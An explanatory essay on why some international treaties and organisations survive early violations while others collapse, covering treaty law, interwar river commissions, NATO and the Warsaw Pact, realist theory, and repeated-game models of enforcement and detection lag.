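# Whether international institutions and treaties survive early violations, and what sustains them

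## Violations, and the ways an institution can end

International institutions are the treaties and organisations through which states commit themselves to common rules. Some keep working for generations after a serious breach of those rules, while others stop almost at once, and scholars disagree about why. The question matters for existing treaties and for some possible future ones. For instance, Finke (2026) works out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* how states might relax or leave a treaty restraining the most capable AI systems.

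The river commissions of interwar Europe show how much outcomes can differ. On 14 November 1936, Germany notified sixteen governments that it no longer accepted the Treaty of Versailles rules on navigable rivers in its territory and would stop working with the commissions set up under them, according to *Section II.—Navigation*, part of the US State Department's annotated edition of the treaty. This affected the commissions for the Rhine, the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube. The Elbe commission had held some thirty sessions since 1920 and had written the river's police rules, according to *International Elbe Commission*, an entry in LONSEA, a database of League of Nations-era organisations. Neither it nor the Oder commission met again, though nobody formally dissolved them, writes Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021) in *What kills international organisations?*. The Central Commission for the Navigation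 of the Rhine (CCNR), which dates from 1815, became inactive in 1940, resumed work in November 1945 and had Germany back by 1950, according to CCNR's *History*. It still operates, and its members adopted resolutions on crew regulations and river policing at the meeting described in CCNR's *Plenary Session Spring 2026* (2026).

### Breaking a treaty and leaving one

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, even if it is called a pact, charter, covenant or protocol. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing in the political science publication Good Authority, give the usual test for an international organisation, which must have at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, meaning a permanent staff. The World Health Organization meets this test. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia,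 was only a treaty because it had two parties and no headquarters. When a member misbehaves, an organisation has officials who can keep working and meetings where members can vote on a penalty, while the parties to a treaty without an organisation must do everything themselves.

A party violates a treaty when it breaks an obligation under it, whether or not anyone detects the violation or the party admits it. A party withdraws when it leaves lawfully under the treaty's terms. A state that withdraws usually gives notice, waits a fixed period and then loses the benefits of membership along with the duties, while a violator may keep the benefits for years.

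Governments often dispute whether a state has violated a treaty or left it. Germany presented its 1936 note as an exit from terms that the victors of 1918 had dictated. Six governments, including Britain and France, objected that one state could not end part of a multilateral treaty by itself. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, complained in the House of Commons that Germany had acted alone during talks and despite assurances it had given the year before (Hansard, 1936). North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty raised the same dispute. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States counts North Korea as a violator.

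Organisations can also push a member out. In a suspension, the other members temporarily take away its vote, seat at meetings or other rights because it has broken a rule; an expulsion is nominally permanent. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022 and report in Good Authority that only a handful proved permanent. Almost 80 per cent of suspended states came back, some without fully making the changes the organisation had demanded. Rich states, oil producers and allies of regional powers were less likely to be suspended, so the absence of a penalty is poor evidence that a state kept the rules.

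When a treaty is suspended, the parties concerned temporarily stop performing their obligations towards one another, but the treaty itself continues to exist.

### What the law allows after a breach

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. It also applies to the founding treaties of organisations, subject to each organisation's own rules. Under Article 42, a treaty can end only in ways that its own text or the convention allows. A breach lets the other parties choose whether to end or suspend the treaty, within the limits set by Article 60, but does not end it automatically.

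Article 60 applies only to a "material breach". That means either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A late report would rarely qualify. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may invoke the breach to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. With more parties the options are narrower:

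- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend the treaty or end it, either towards the violator alone or for everybody. The violator has no say in the decision.
- A party that the breach has specially affected may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations altogether if the treaty is of such a kind that one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the rest.

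An arms limit fits the last description well, because a state that respects its ceiling while a rival secretly exceeds it is in danger even if every other party complies. Suspension is also the option most likely to unravel a treaty, since each state that suspends gives its neighbours a further reason to do so. Even in this case, when one party breaks a multilateral treaty, another party acting alone may only suspend it, not terminate it. States also may not respond to a breach by withdrawing the protection that humanitarian treaties give to individuals, because that would harm people who had no part in the breach.

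The procedure is slow. A state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one either side can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach can lose the right to invoke it later if it accepts, in words or by its conduct, that the treaty continues. This is a risk for governments that overlook a violation in order to save a treaty.

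Most of the remaining rules favour continuity. While a treaty is suspended, its parties must avoid acts that would obstruct its return to operation. A multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. Under the United Nations' *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, even war does not automatically end or suspend treaties between the states fighting it, although the Articles contain no presumption that every treaty continues.

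Three articles of the Vienna Convention apply to a state that has suffered no breach but wants to leave a treaty. Under Article 54, it may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on leaving. A state may leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 allows a state to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, it removed an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty. A state cannot use this ground to leave a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change.

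In practice, states can leave more freely than treaty texts allow. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no case in which an organisation refused to let a member leave, even where its founding treaty had no exit provision. And no treaty article could have stopped Germany in 1936. But the law of treaties does affect whether the remaining states are still bound, to whom, and how they may respond.

### How organisations come to an end

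Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who has traced the fate of 561 organisations founded since 1815, describes several legal ways an organisation can end. Its founding treaty can expire. Its members can dissolve it, as those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, voted to do in 1991. They can replace it with another body or merge it into one. They can also stop using it, and after a prolonged period, usually ten years or more, lawyers no longer regard its founding treaty as binding, as happened with the Elbe and Oder commissions.

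Treaties without an organisation expire or lapse similarly. New START has expired, and Russia had announced well before then that it was suspending its participation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, allowed any party to terminate it for all parties by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. Drafters who want a treaty to survive one departure have to avoid such a clause.

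Violation is not one of these routes. A breach can end an organisation only if its members then vote to dissolve it, set up a rival or stop sending delegates. This makes the link between violation and collapse hard to trace, because the recorded cause will be a vote or a long period of inactivity. Mergers are also hard to classify. The International Bureau of Education, an exchange for research on schooling, gave up its separate existence in 1969 to join UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, but kept much of its independence there. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats it as a typical survivor, though it would count as having ended under a stricter definition that required an organisation to remain a separate legal person.

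### Three senses of survival

An institution can survive in three senses. It survives in its *legal existence* as long as its treaty is in force and nobody has dissolved it. It survives in its *membership* as long as states remain in it, above all the states whose conduct the treaty was meant to change. It survives in its *effect on behaviour* if governments act differently from how they would without it. Scholars call an institution that still exists legally but has lost its effect a "zombie", or a paper institution.

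The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, came close to that condition. It had levied dues, planned works and tried offences at the mouth of the river. In August 1938 Britain, France and Romania agreed to transfer those powers to a Romanian board (US State Department, *3° Special clauses relating to the Danube (Art. 346 to 353)*). Germany joined the following year. The commission still existed legally and had gained a member, but it had given up most of its control over shipping. By contrast, Germany left the Rhine commission in 1936, but German authorities kept contributing to the revision of the police and inspection rules, so some of the commission's effect on behaviour outlasted Germany's membership.

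It is much harder to establish whether a treaty changes states' behaviour than to check whether it is in force or count its members, because this requires a judgement about what states would otherwise have done. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties, and Finke notes that only 57 of them had submitted the emissions plans due in February 2025 by that September. The late plans are clear evidence of missed obligations, but we can't infer from them how much the parties would have emitted without the agreement.

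Researchers tend to use the measure that is easiest to apply. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studies formal organisations partly because it is easier to tell when they have ended than when an informal norm has faded. That choice is sensible, but it means the best long-run statistics mainly record whether an institution legally exists, though they also count prolonged disuse as an ending. A treaty can therefore count as surviving while its parties ignore it.

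### Why an early violation may do more damage

Old institutions have a record of compliance that helps protect them, and new ones do not. After forty years of general compliance, a single breach looks like an exception. In the second year of a treaty, the same breach is much of what governments know about one another's intentions, and the response to it is their first real evidence of how violations are treated. If the violator faces no consequences, states that had meant to comply have reason to reconsider.

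The other protection is that people and organizations come to depend on the institution. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explains how this happens by drawing on historical institutionalism, a school that studies how early choices narrow later ones. Governments adjust their policies and routines to the rules, staff and officials gain expertise that would be worth less elsewhere, and other bodies develop practices that would be disrupted if the institution were removed. This dependence takes time to build. When a violation comes early, few ministries or firms stand to lose much from a collapse, and few will press their governments to prevent one.

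The evidence for this is only suggestive. Young organisations do end at higher rates, especially in times of upheaval, but the shocks in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data are wars, depressions and decolonisation, not treaty breaches. Fragile organisations also tend to end early, so some of the apparent benefit of age may come from the survival of sturdier ones. Youth may also be an advantage. An old organisation can be rigid and out of date, while a new one presumably still reflects what its members want, which gives them reason to repair it.

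Other governments cannot react to a secret breach until they learn of it. If a violation begins in a treaty's second year and they discover it in the twentieth, the institution will have two decades of routine behind it, but the violator will also have an eighteen-year head start.

The main theories differ on what sustains an institution after a violation. Scholars who emphasize power argue that it lasts as long as the strongest states want it to. Those who emphasize enforcement argue that it lasts when would-be violators expect to be caught and to lose more from the penalty than they gain from the violation. Those who emphasize flexibility consider rigid terms the danger, and expect a treaty to last longer if a party in difficulty can lawfully suspend an obligation, renegotiate it or leave. Those who emphasize habit, staff and norms expect institutions to outlive their original purposes,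 because officials defend them and governments come to treat their rules as normal practice.

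## Explanations from power

Realism is the school of international relations that explains states' behaviour mainly by how power is distributed among them. Realists accept that states create organisations and sign treaties, and often follow their rules, but doubt that these institutions have much effect of their own. On this view, a violation endangers an institution only if it shows that powerful states no longer want the institution, or that a newly powerful state rejects it.

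### The realist argument

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) derives the argument from five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some military capacity to hurt the others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, now or later. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. No single assumption implies that states will be aggressive, but together they give each state reason to fear the rest, rely on itself and seek more power than its rivals have.

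Cooperation then faces two obstacles. One is the fear of cheating, which is worst in military matters because a cheat can quickly gain a decisive lead. The other is concern about relative gains, meaning how much a state gets compared with its rival. This concern can make a treaty fail even if every party obeys it. Suppose a treaty would leave one state better off by 4 units and its rival by 7. The first state should sign if it cares only about its own gain. But if it expects the rival to turn the extra 3 units into weapons, it may refuse, or may sign and later leave. Mearsheimer cites Stephen Krasner's research on international communications, where governments worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more.

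States do make deals in such a world. Mearsheimer's examples include the arms control agreements of the Cold War, which roughly matched the balance of power between the superpowers and dealt with their fears of cheating. But he holds that the most powerful states shape the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. He also holds that institutions have only a marginal effect on how states behave, a claim that an organisation's legal survival, even for two centuries, would not contradict.

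Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist theorist of the late twentieth century, applied the argument to the survival of institutions. *NATO expansion* (Waltz 2000) argues that stronger states create and maintain institutions to serve what they believe, sometimes wrongly, to be their interests. *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, published the same year, adds that institutions must stay close to the underlying distribution of power or "court failure". Waltz's example is the Bretton Woods system, under which governments fixed their currencies to the dollar and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. In 1971 the system no longer suited the United States, and President Nixon stopped the exchange. The fixed rates collapsed within two years, yet the International Monetary Fund, which had overseen them, still exists. Waltz allows for this by claiming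 only that institutions survive "in their original form" as long as they serve their creators. That makes the claim easier to defend, since few old institutions keep their original form, whichever theory is right.

Related work deals with hegemony, the dominance of one state over the others. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarises it, great wars and depressions give newly powerful states the chance to build institutions that lock in their advantage. She infers that existing institutions should be in danger if they favoured declining powers and safe if they suit rising ones. The push to dismantle institutions should therefore come from newly powerful states that the old rules disadvantage.

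For violations, the realist argument implies the following:

- When a weak state breaks a rule, the strong punish it or ignore it, and the institution carries on either way.
- When a strong state breaks a rule, the others usually cannot punish it. Either they put up with the breach, which amounts to an exemption (the great-power veto in the United Nations writes something like this into law), or the institution ends because the strong state has finished with it.
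- Institutions die mostly when power shifts. The long-run data broadly agree, though several other theories predict the same.

### The river commissions after 1936

Germany left the Rhine, Elbe and Oder commissions on the same day and for the same stated reasons, so its exit alone cannot explain why only the Rhine commission still meets. A realist would look at who controlled the rivers after Germany lost the war. The western Allies held the Rhine, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni says is why its commission could resume. The Oder lay inside the Soviet sphere, and the Elbe crossed the line between the two blocs. This suggests that no power able to revive those two commissions had much reason to, but she does not trace their last years closely enough to confirm it.

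She does trace the European Commission of the Danube, and the realist account fits it well. After the First World War the victors gave Britain, France and Italy seats beside the states along the river and expelled Russia and Turkey, partly to block a revival of German or Russian power. Germany and the Soviet Union later ended the commission. Germany, which had joined only the year before, declared it dissolved in August 1940. When the victors of the Second World War met in Belgrade in 1948 to discuss restoring it, the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river. It rejected British, French and American proposals for free navigation under a revised commission. A new convention followed under Soviet leadership, without the western powers, and the commitment to free navigation soon withered.

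The Danube case also suggests that age alone does not protect a commission. The Rhine commission was more than a century old in 1936, while the Elbe commission had first met in 1920, so age could explain their different fates as easily as power could. But the Danube commission was eighty years old. It was also unusually independent, able to collect tolls, borrow privately and issue binding regulations without its members' approval. When the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 left it close to bankruptcy, it sold bonds secured on the tolls, and private loans kept it solvent when river trade shrank in the 1930s. Its age and independence did not save it once the Soviet Union, which dominated the river, wanted a different arrangement. However, the commission had already given up most of its powers to Romania in 1938, so the Soviet Union was refusing to revive a body that others had weakened.

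Power explains less about the Rhine. Between 1936 and the war, German authorities kept contributing to the rules of a commission their government had renounced. Realists could answer that shipping regulations are easy to follow and useful to everyone. They have always conceded that institutions have marginal effects of this sort. The Allies' decision to bring back the old commission is harder to explain, because in 1945 they could have imposed any arrangement they liked on the river. Their control made a western-run body possible, but it does not explain why they chose one dating from 1815 over a new one.

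### The Warsaw Pact and NATO

The United States and its partners founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949 as an alliance against the Soviet Union. Waltz describes NATO and the Warsaw Pact as treaties of guarantee, because a single superpower supplied most of the security in each. Lesser members could defect without much consequence. France left NATO's military command and China broke with the Soviet bloc, and neither departure shifted the balance between the two sides. Whether such an alliance survives should therefore depend on the superpower that guarantees it.

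The Warsaw Pact's history supports the explanation from power. Its treaty bound members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, but in 1968 the Soviet Union led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, a fellow member. The pact survived this violation and ended only in 1991, after the Soviet Union had stopped using force to hold its allies. By 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO.

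Realists also expected NATO to decline after the Cold War. Waltz predicted that it would ultimately disappear, and by 1994 Mearsheimer was writing that it must either disappear or rebuild itself to reflect the new distribution of power. Instead, NATO took on new missions in the Balkans and admitted new members.

Waltz gives three reasons. The first is that large organisations are hard to close. NATO's headquarters employed 2,640 officials in 1993, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs. He gives more weight to the second, American interests. The United States used the alliance to keep its hold on European foreign and military policy, and in 1991 Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, wrote to warn European members against forming independent positions on defence. The third reason is domestic politics. President Clinton promoted enlargement in cities with many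 voters of East European descent, and arms manufacturers expected to sell weapons to the new members.

The end of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), another American-led alliance, supports the emphasis on what the guarantor wants. SEATO was founded to resist communist expansion and dissolved after the United States and China improved their relations in the 1970s. The United States had the power to keep both SEATO and NATO going, but it worked to preserve only NATO.

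Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, instead distinguishes an alliance's specific assets, which serve one purpose, from its general assets, which can serve many. NATO had both. After 1990 it discarded much of what it had needed against the Soviet Union. It cut its shorter-range nuclear forces in Europe by 80 per cent, and the United States reduced its troops there from 325,000 to 100,000. NATO kept its consultation procedures, its integrated military command and the common standards that let its members' forces work together, and it used them in Bosnia. Some of these assets had served more than one purpose even during the Cold War. For instance, NATO created the integrated command in response to the Soviet threat, but the command also reassured West Germany's neighbours about German rearmament.

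Wallander concedes that American power and policy mattered, but argues that the United States could not have created these assets from scratch in the 1990s and might not have tried. Her evidence on how NATO adapted is good, since she interviewed fifteen American officials involved in the changes and read the alliance's documents. Her evidence on why NATO outlived other alliances is weaker, because she studied no alliance that failed. The officials may also have been inclined to credit procedures over their own government's pressure.

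Comparing the Warsaw Pact with NATO cannot settle the matter either, because too much differed between them. The Soviet Union was losing the ability to lead, and its allies were eager to leave. The United States was stronger than ever, and former enemies were asking to join its alliance. A realist can attribute the outcomes to the strength of each guarantor, while an institutionalist, who thinks institutions have effects of their own, can attribute them to what members gained from belonging. A violation did not decide either alliance's fate in these years, so the comparison shows at most how far institutions depend on powerful sponsors.

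### Whether the argument can fail

Critics object that realists often infer a state's interests from the outcome they are trying to explain. On this reasoning, NATO's survival shows that the United States wanted it, but its dissolution would have shown that the United States no longer needed it. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, make a version of this objection. They note that in 1990 Mearsheimer forecast the decline of NATO and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, yet both were soon expanding. They argue that he then retreated to the broader claim that institutions have minimal influence, which is harder to disprove. They also ask why major governments would put so much money and reputation into institutions that make no difference.

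Waltz replies that they do it to serve what they believe to be their interests. He blames the mistaken forecast on underestimating "America's folly", not on the theory, which describes the pressures on states but does not determine how they respond. A state with no serious rival can ignore those pressures for a long time. He also maintains that the forecast was partly right, because an alliance without an enemy has lost its main function and the large European members announced deep cuts in their forces as early as July 1990.

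The reply is partly convincing, because Bartholomew's letter predates NATO's enlargement and is evidence of what the United States wanted, so the explanation is not simply circular. However, the original prediction rested on the distribution of power, which anyone could observe in 1990, while the later explanation rests on American preferences, including the electoral needs of one president. Nobody can deduce those preferences from the distribution of power, so the theory predicts least when a single state dominates. John Ruggie, another critic of Mearsheimer, adds that American policymakers after 1945 pursued institutional goals of their own in founding NATO and supporting the United Nations, often against realist opposition. If he is right, American interests already included some of the ideas about institutions that realists treat as secondary.

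Institutionalists can make the same circular argument. Wallander warns against concluding that states valued an institution merely because they preserved it. Both schools can avoid this problem by using records made before the outcome to establish what the strong states wanted, and then checking whether they got it.

Put that way, the power explanation would be weakened if an institution kept changing what states do after the strongest states had tried to close it, or if a powerful state repeatedly obeyed a burdensome rule that it could have broken without being punished. It would also be weakened if a weak state's violation brought down an institution that strong states were still trying to save. Wallander suggests a milder counterexample, the European Union, which grew stronger in the 1990s although the United States was at best indifferent to it. Realists can plausibly answer that France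 and Germany were the powers that mattered there, but they need to say in advance whose power matters for which institution.

The Bank for International Settlements comes closer to a real test. Seven states founded it in 1930 to handle Germany's war reparations and help central banks cooperate. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation at the earliest possible moment. The US Treasury was strongly hostile, partly because the bank had assisted Germany during the war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes how the bank's board met in 1946 to plan its defence and how the governor of Belgium's central bank went to Washington to lobby for it. In 1948 the bank agreed to hand over looted gold it had received from Germany. The demand for liquidation lapsed soon afterwards, and the bank still operates. Its directors helped to persuade the strongest state in the world to stop seeking its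 closure. A realist can reply that the United States changed its mind, perhaps because it now wanted European finance to recover, and never used its full power against the bank.

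## Explanations from enforcement

Scholars who emphasize enforcement agree with realists that states are self-interested and fear that others will cheat, but they are more hopeful because they think states can police a treaty themselves. On this view, a treaty is in danger when violations become harder to detect or more rewarding, or when the other parties are no longer willing to respond.

### The repeated game

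The argument rests on a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two states have promised to limit their missiles, and each year each state chooses whether to comply or cheat. A state's payoff for the year is R if both comply and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S. Cheating gives a state a higher payoff that year whatever the other does, since T is larger than R and P is larger than S. If the two play only once, both cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

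Writers on world politics have often used a single play of the prisoner's dilemma to explain why cooperation is rare. Keohane (1984) replied in *After Hegemony* that governments usually play the game repeatedly, and can stop cooperating with a partner that breaks its word. Robert Axelrod tested the repeated game in computer tournaments between programs submitted by specialists. "Tit for tat", which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, won twice. Axelrod (2000) attributes cooperation among egoists to the "shadow of the future". The players must not know when the game will end, because they would have a reason to cheat in a known last round, and therefore in the round before it.

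A short calculation gives the exact condition. Suppose each state complies until it discovers cheating and then never complies again, a policy known as "grim". Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values next year's payoff relative to this year's.

- A state that always complies gets R every year. Its discounted total is R + dR + d^2R + …, which equals R/(1 − d).
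- If a state cheats and the other discovers it after one year, the cheat gets T once and P in every later year. Its total is T + dP/(1 − d).

Compliance pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so a state complies if it values next year at least half as much as this one. At d = 0.9, permanent compliance is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. S does not appear in the condition because the victim bears it. S matters when a state decides whether to sign, since a state that fears a ruinous S may stay out of a treaty that its partner would have kept.

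Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat every year, cheating is the best reply, however patient both are. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found that people cooperate more often when cooperation can last in theory, but that this alone does not mean most of them will. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different threshold for players who can communicate before they choose, as diplomats can, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

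### How long cheating can stay hidden

The calculation so far assumes that a cheat enjoys only one year before discovery. Suppose instead that the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, is k years. The cheat then collects T for k years and P afterwards, and the same steps give:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Since d is below 1, d^k shrinks as the lag grows. With the payoffs above and d = 0.9, d^k is 0.53 for a lag of six years, above the threshold of 0.5. For a lag of seven years it is 0.48, so cheating is better than complying. Cheating yields a total of 28.7 if it goes undiscovered for six years and 30.9 if it goes undiscovered for seven, compared with 30 for complying.

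A larger gain from cheating changes the result much more. If T rises to 15, the threshold rises to 12/14, or about 0.86, and compliance is worthwhile only if the other parties discover cheating within about a year and a half. The table gives the longest lag, in years, at which compliance is still worthwhile when R = 3 and P = 1.

| Discount factor | T = 5 | T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
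| 0.90 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 3.0 |

Heavier penalties can make up for slower detection, up to a point. Suppose that, with T = 15, the other parties stop cooperating and impose permanent sanctions that lower the violator's annual payoff after discovery from 1 to −9. The threshold drops back to 0.5, and a lag of six years becomes tolerable again. However, a government that expects to lose power or fight a war within a few years may have a low d, and distant sanctions will then do little to deter it.

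Doubt about a treaty's future has the same effect as impatience. If both states see a one-in-ten chance each year that the treaty will collapse for some unrelated reason, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. With T = 5, the longest tolerable lag falls from six full years to three. Expecting a collapse can therefore help cause one, and an early violation may do some of its damage by making governments expect a collapse.

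These figures are illustrative, because nobody can measure a government's gains and losses so precisely. They are also based on the assumption that the gains from cheating stop at discovery. A lead in weapons or frontier AI might last beyond that point, which would shorten the tolerable lag further.

### When the evidence is unclear

Cheating is rarely as easy to identify as it is in the model. A shipment of chemicals may be meant for fertiliser or for weapons, and a government may miss a deadline as a provocation or because a ministry is understaffed. Permanent punishment is therefore dangerous, because sooner or later a false alarm will end a treaty that nobody has broken. Under tit for tat, if one state wrongly believes that the other has cheated and retaliates, the second copies the retaliation a year later, and the two can go on punishing each other in turn indefinitely.

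*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem in cartels. Each firm in a cartel promises to restrict its output, but sees only the market price, which may fall because a partner has secretly sold more or because customers want less. In the model, when the price falls far enough, the firms abandon the cartel for a fixed period and then resume it. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even though no firm has cheated. The firms cannot ignore low prices, because then each could cheat without punishment.

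A treaty could work in a similar way. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9 again, and discovery after one year, a state gains 2 by cheating. It then loses 2 in each year of punishment, the difference between R and P, which discounting reduces to 1.8 for the first year and 1.6 for the second. One year of punishment is therefore too short to deter cheating, but two years are enough. If punishment is permanent, false alarms that occur on average once in every ten years of compliance would reduce the treaty's value to each state from 30 to about 20.5. If punishment lasts two years, it still deters cheating, and the treaty is worth about 27.

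A treaty can survive periods when it has no effect on behaviour. Such a lapse occurs during a limited punishment, and although an observer might think the treaty had ended, the lapse helps make the parties comply in other years. Its legal counterpart is suspension.

This leniency is not possible when detection is slow. If cheating goes undiscovered for six years, the violator gains so much that the other party must withhold cooperation for at least 21 years to deter it. Quick verification therefore both discourages violations and allows the parties to respond to one with a penalty short enough for the treaty to recover.

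It is less clear that people punish in this measured way. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment that tested Green and Porter's theory. Being able to monitor one another was a key factor in helping subjects collude, as the theory implies. But their behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones. If governments behave like these subjects, a false alarm is more dangerous than the theory suggests, unless the treaty sets the length of the penalty.

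### The temptation to forgive

The threat of permanent punishment is also weak because the victim has a reason to end the punishment early. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that diplomats can meet at any time and agree to start again. After a violation, the two states in the example would each get 1 a year for as long as the punishment lasted, but 3 a year if they resumed cooperation, so both would want to renegotiate. A state that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment, so the threat fails to sustain the treaty.

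The remedy is a punishment that the injured party prefers to forgiveness. Barrett uses a strategy called "Getting-Even", under which a state cooperates unless it has cheated less often than another player has. If a state cheats for 20 periods and then returns to compliance, a victim playing tit for tat would forgive it almost at once. A victim playing Getting-Even withholds its own cooperation for 20 periods while the offender complies. The victim gets T in those periods, which is more than it would get by forgiving the offender, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The offender accepts the punishment because it leads back to full cooperation.

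Compensation does something similar, since the offender pays and the injured state gains from insisting on payment. But a government that must comply for a long time while the other state does not may prefer to leave the treaty, especially if the other state threatens its security. The strategy also requires both sides to agree on how much cheating took place, which they often dispute.

### Punishment by many parties

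When an agreement has only two parties, the victim of a violation is also the one who punishes it. When there are many, punishment is a public good: it benefits every party, including those that didn't help provide it, so each would prefer that others confront the violator. Keohane notes that countries are unlikely to retaliate severely against a violation that harms each of them only a little, even if the total harm is large. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade from 1948, had a procedure for retaliation, but by the time Keohane was writing, its members had used it only once, without effect.

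Barrett shows how the number of parties limits what threats they can credibly make. Suppose each country that complies with a treaty, for instance by cutting pollution, provides a benefit b to every country, itself included, at a cost c to itself. If all N countries comply, each gets bN − c. One of them then cheats, and later returns to compliance to make amends while the other N − 1 countries punish it by withholding their own cuts. Each punisher receives only b, the benefit from the one country that is complying. If the punishers forgave the offender and went back to full cooperation, each would get bN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b ≥ bN − c, which means:

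N ≤ 1 + c/b

Barrett concludes that global treaties of this kind can be fully self-enforcing only when there is little to gain from them, because countries that punish a violator also give up the treaty's benefits, and they lose more when those benefits are larger. Suppose each country that cooperates gives up c and provides b to every country, including itself. The others punish a violator by withholding their cooperation while it cooperates. If b = 3 and c = 4, a country in a two-country treaty gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so the threat to punish is credible. With three countries, punishing still yields 3 but forgiving yields 5, so the threat is not credible. If b = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 from it. With the first set of payoffs, a treaty among 150 countries would be worth 446 to each, but they could not enforce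 it.

This result depends on assumptions that many treaties do not meet. The countries in the model are identical, and their only punishment is to stop providing the shared benefit. The result also concerns only full cooperation, so partial cooperation might survive with more members. Parties to real treaties can punish in other ways. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between parties and non-parties. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring states from staying out and helping to enforce compliance among members. A trade restriction can target one country without requiring others to damage the ozone layer in response.

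Keohane describes two further ways around the problem. One is to link issues. A government that wants to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with an illegal import quota may hold back if its partners could respond by closing their markets to its semiconductors. The other is reputation. A government that breaks its word will find it harder to get good terms in later agreements, even if no one organises a punishment. But reputation only deters violations that others can see, and it has less effect on a government that expects to need few favours. This may be true of powerful states, which is one reason the explanations from power and enforcement often lead to the same predictions about strong violators.

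Keohane also explains why members might repair an institution even when they are unhappy with it. Building one takes long negotiations under uncertainty, and sometimes a dominant state or a sudden crisis to force agreement. Once it exists, it gives governments information about one another and makes further agreements easier to reach. A flawed institution can therefore be better than any replacement the members could realistically agree on, so Keohane expects institutions to "evolve rather than to die". On this account, members would abandon an institution after a violation only if the harm outweighed the difficulty of building a new one.

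A state can take advantage of a treaty by declining to join as well as by cheating. In a second model, Barrett assumes that every state keeps its promises, so compliance needs no enforcement. With five countries, b = 3 and c = 4, two sign and three stay out. The signatories get 2 each, while the others get 6 each. In this model, the worst a signatory could do by cheating is to act as it would if it left. Any threat strong enough to keep states in a treaty is therefore strong enough to make them comply, but only if cheating is as visible as leaving.

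### What a good record of compliance proves

States comply with most treaties, and formal penalties for breaking them are rare. Members of what critics call the managerial school, who attribute most breaches to unclear rules or weak administration, take this as evidence that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the facts but dispute the inference. They compare it to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost three quarters of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect one another to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that treaties require little.

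They argue that the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. Each state needs to threaten only two periods of punishment to sustain a 5 per cent reduction. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can support a reduction of no more than about 37 per cent.

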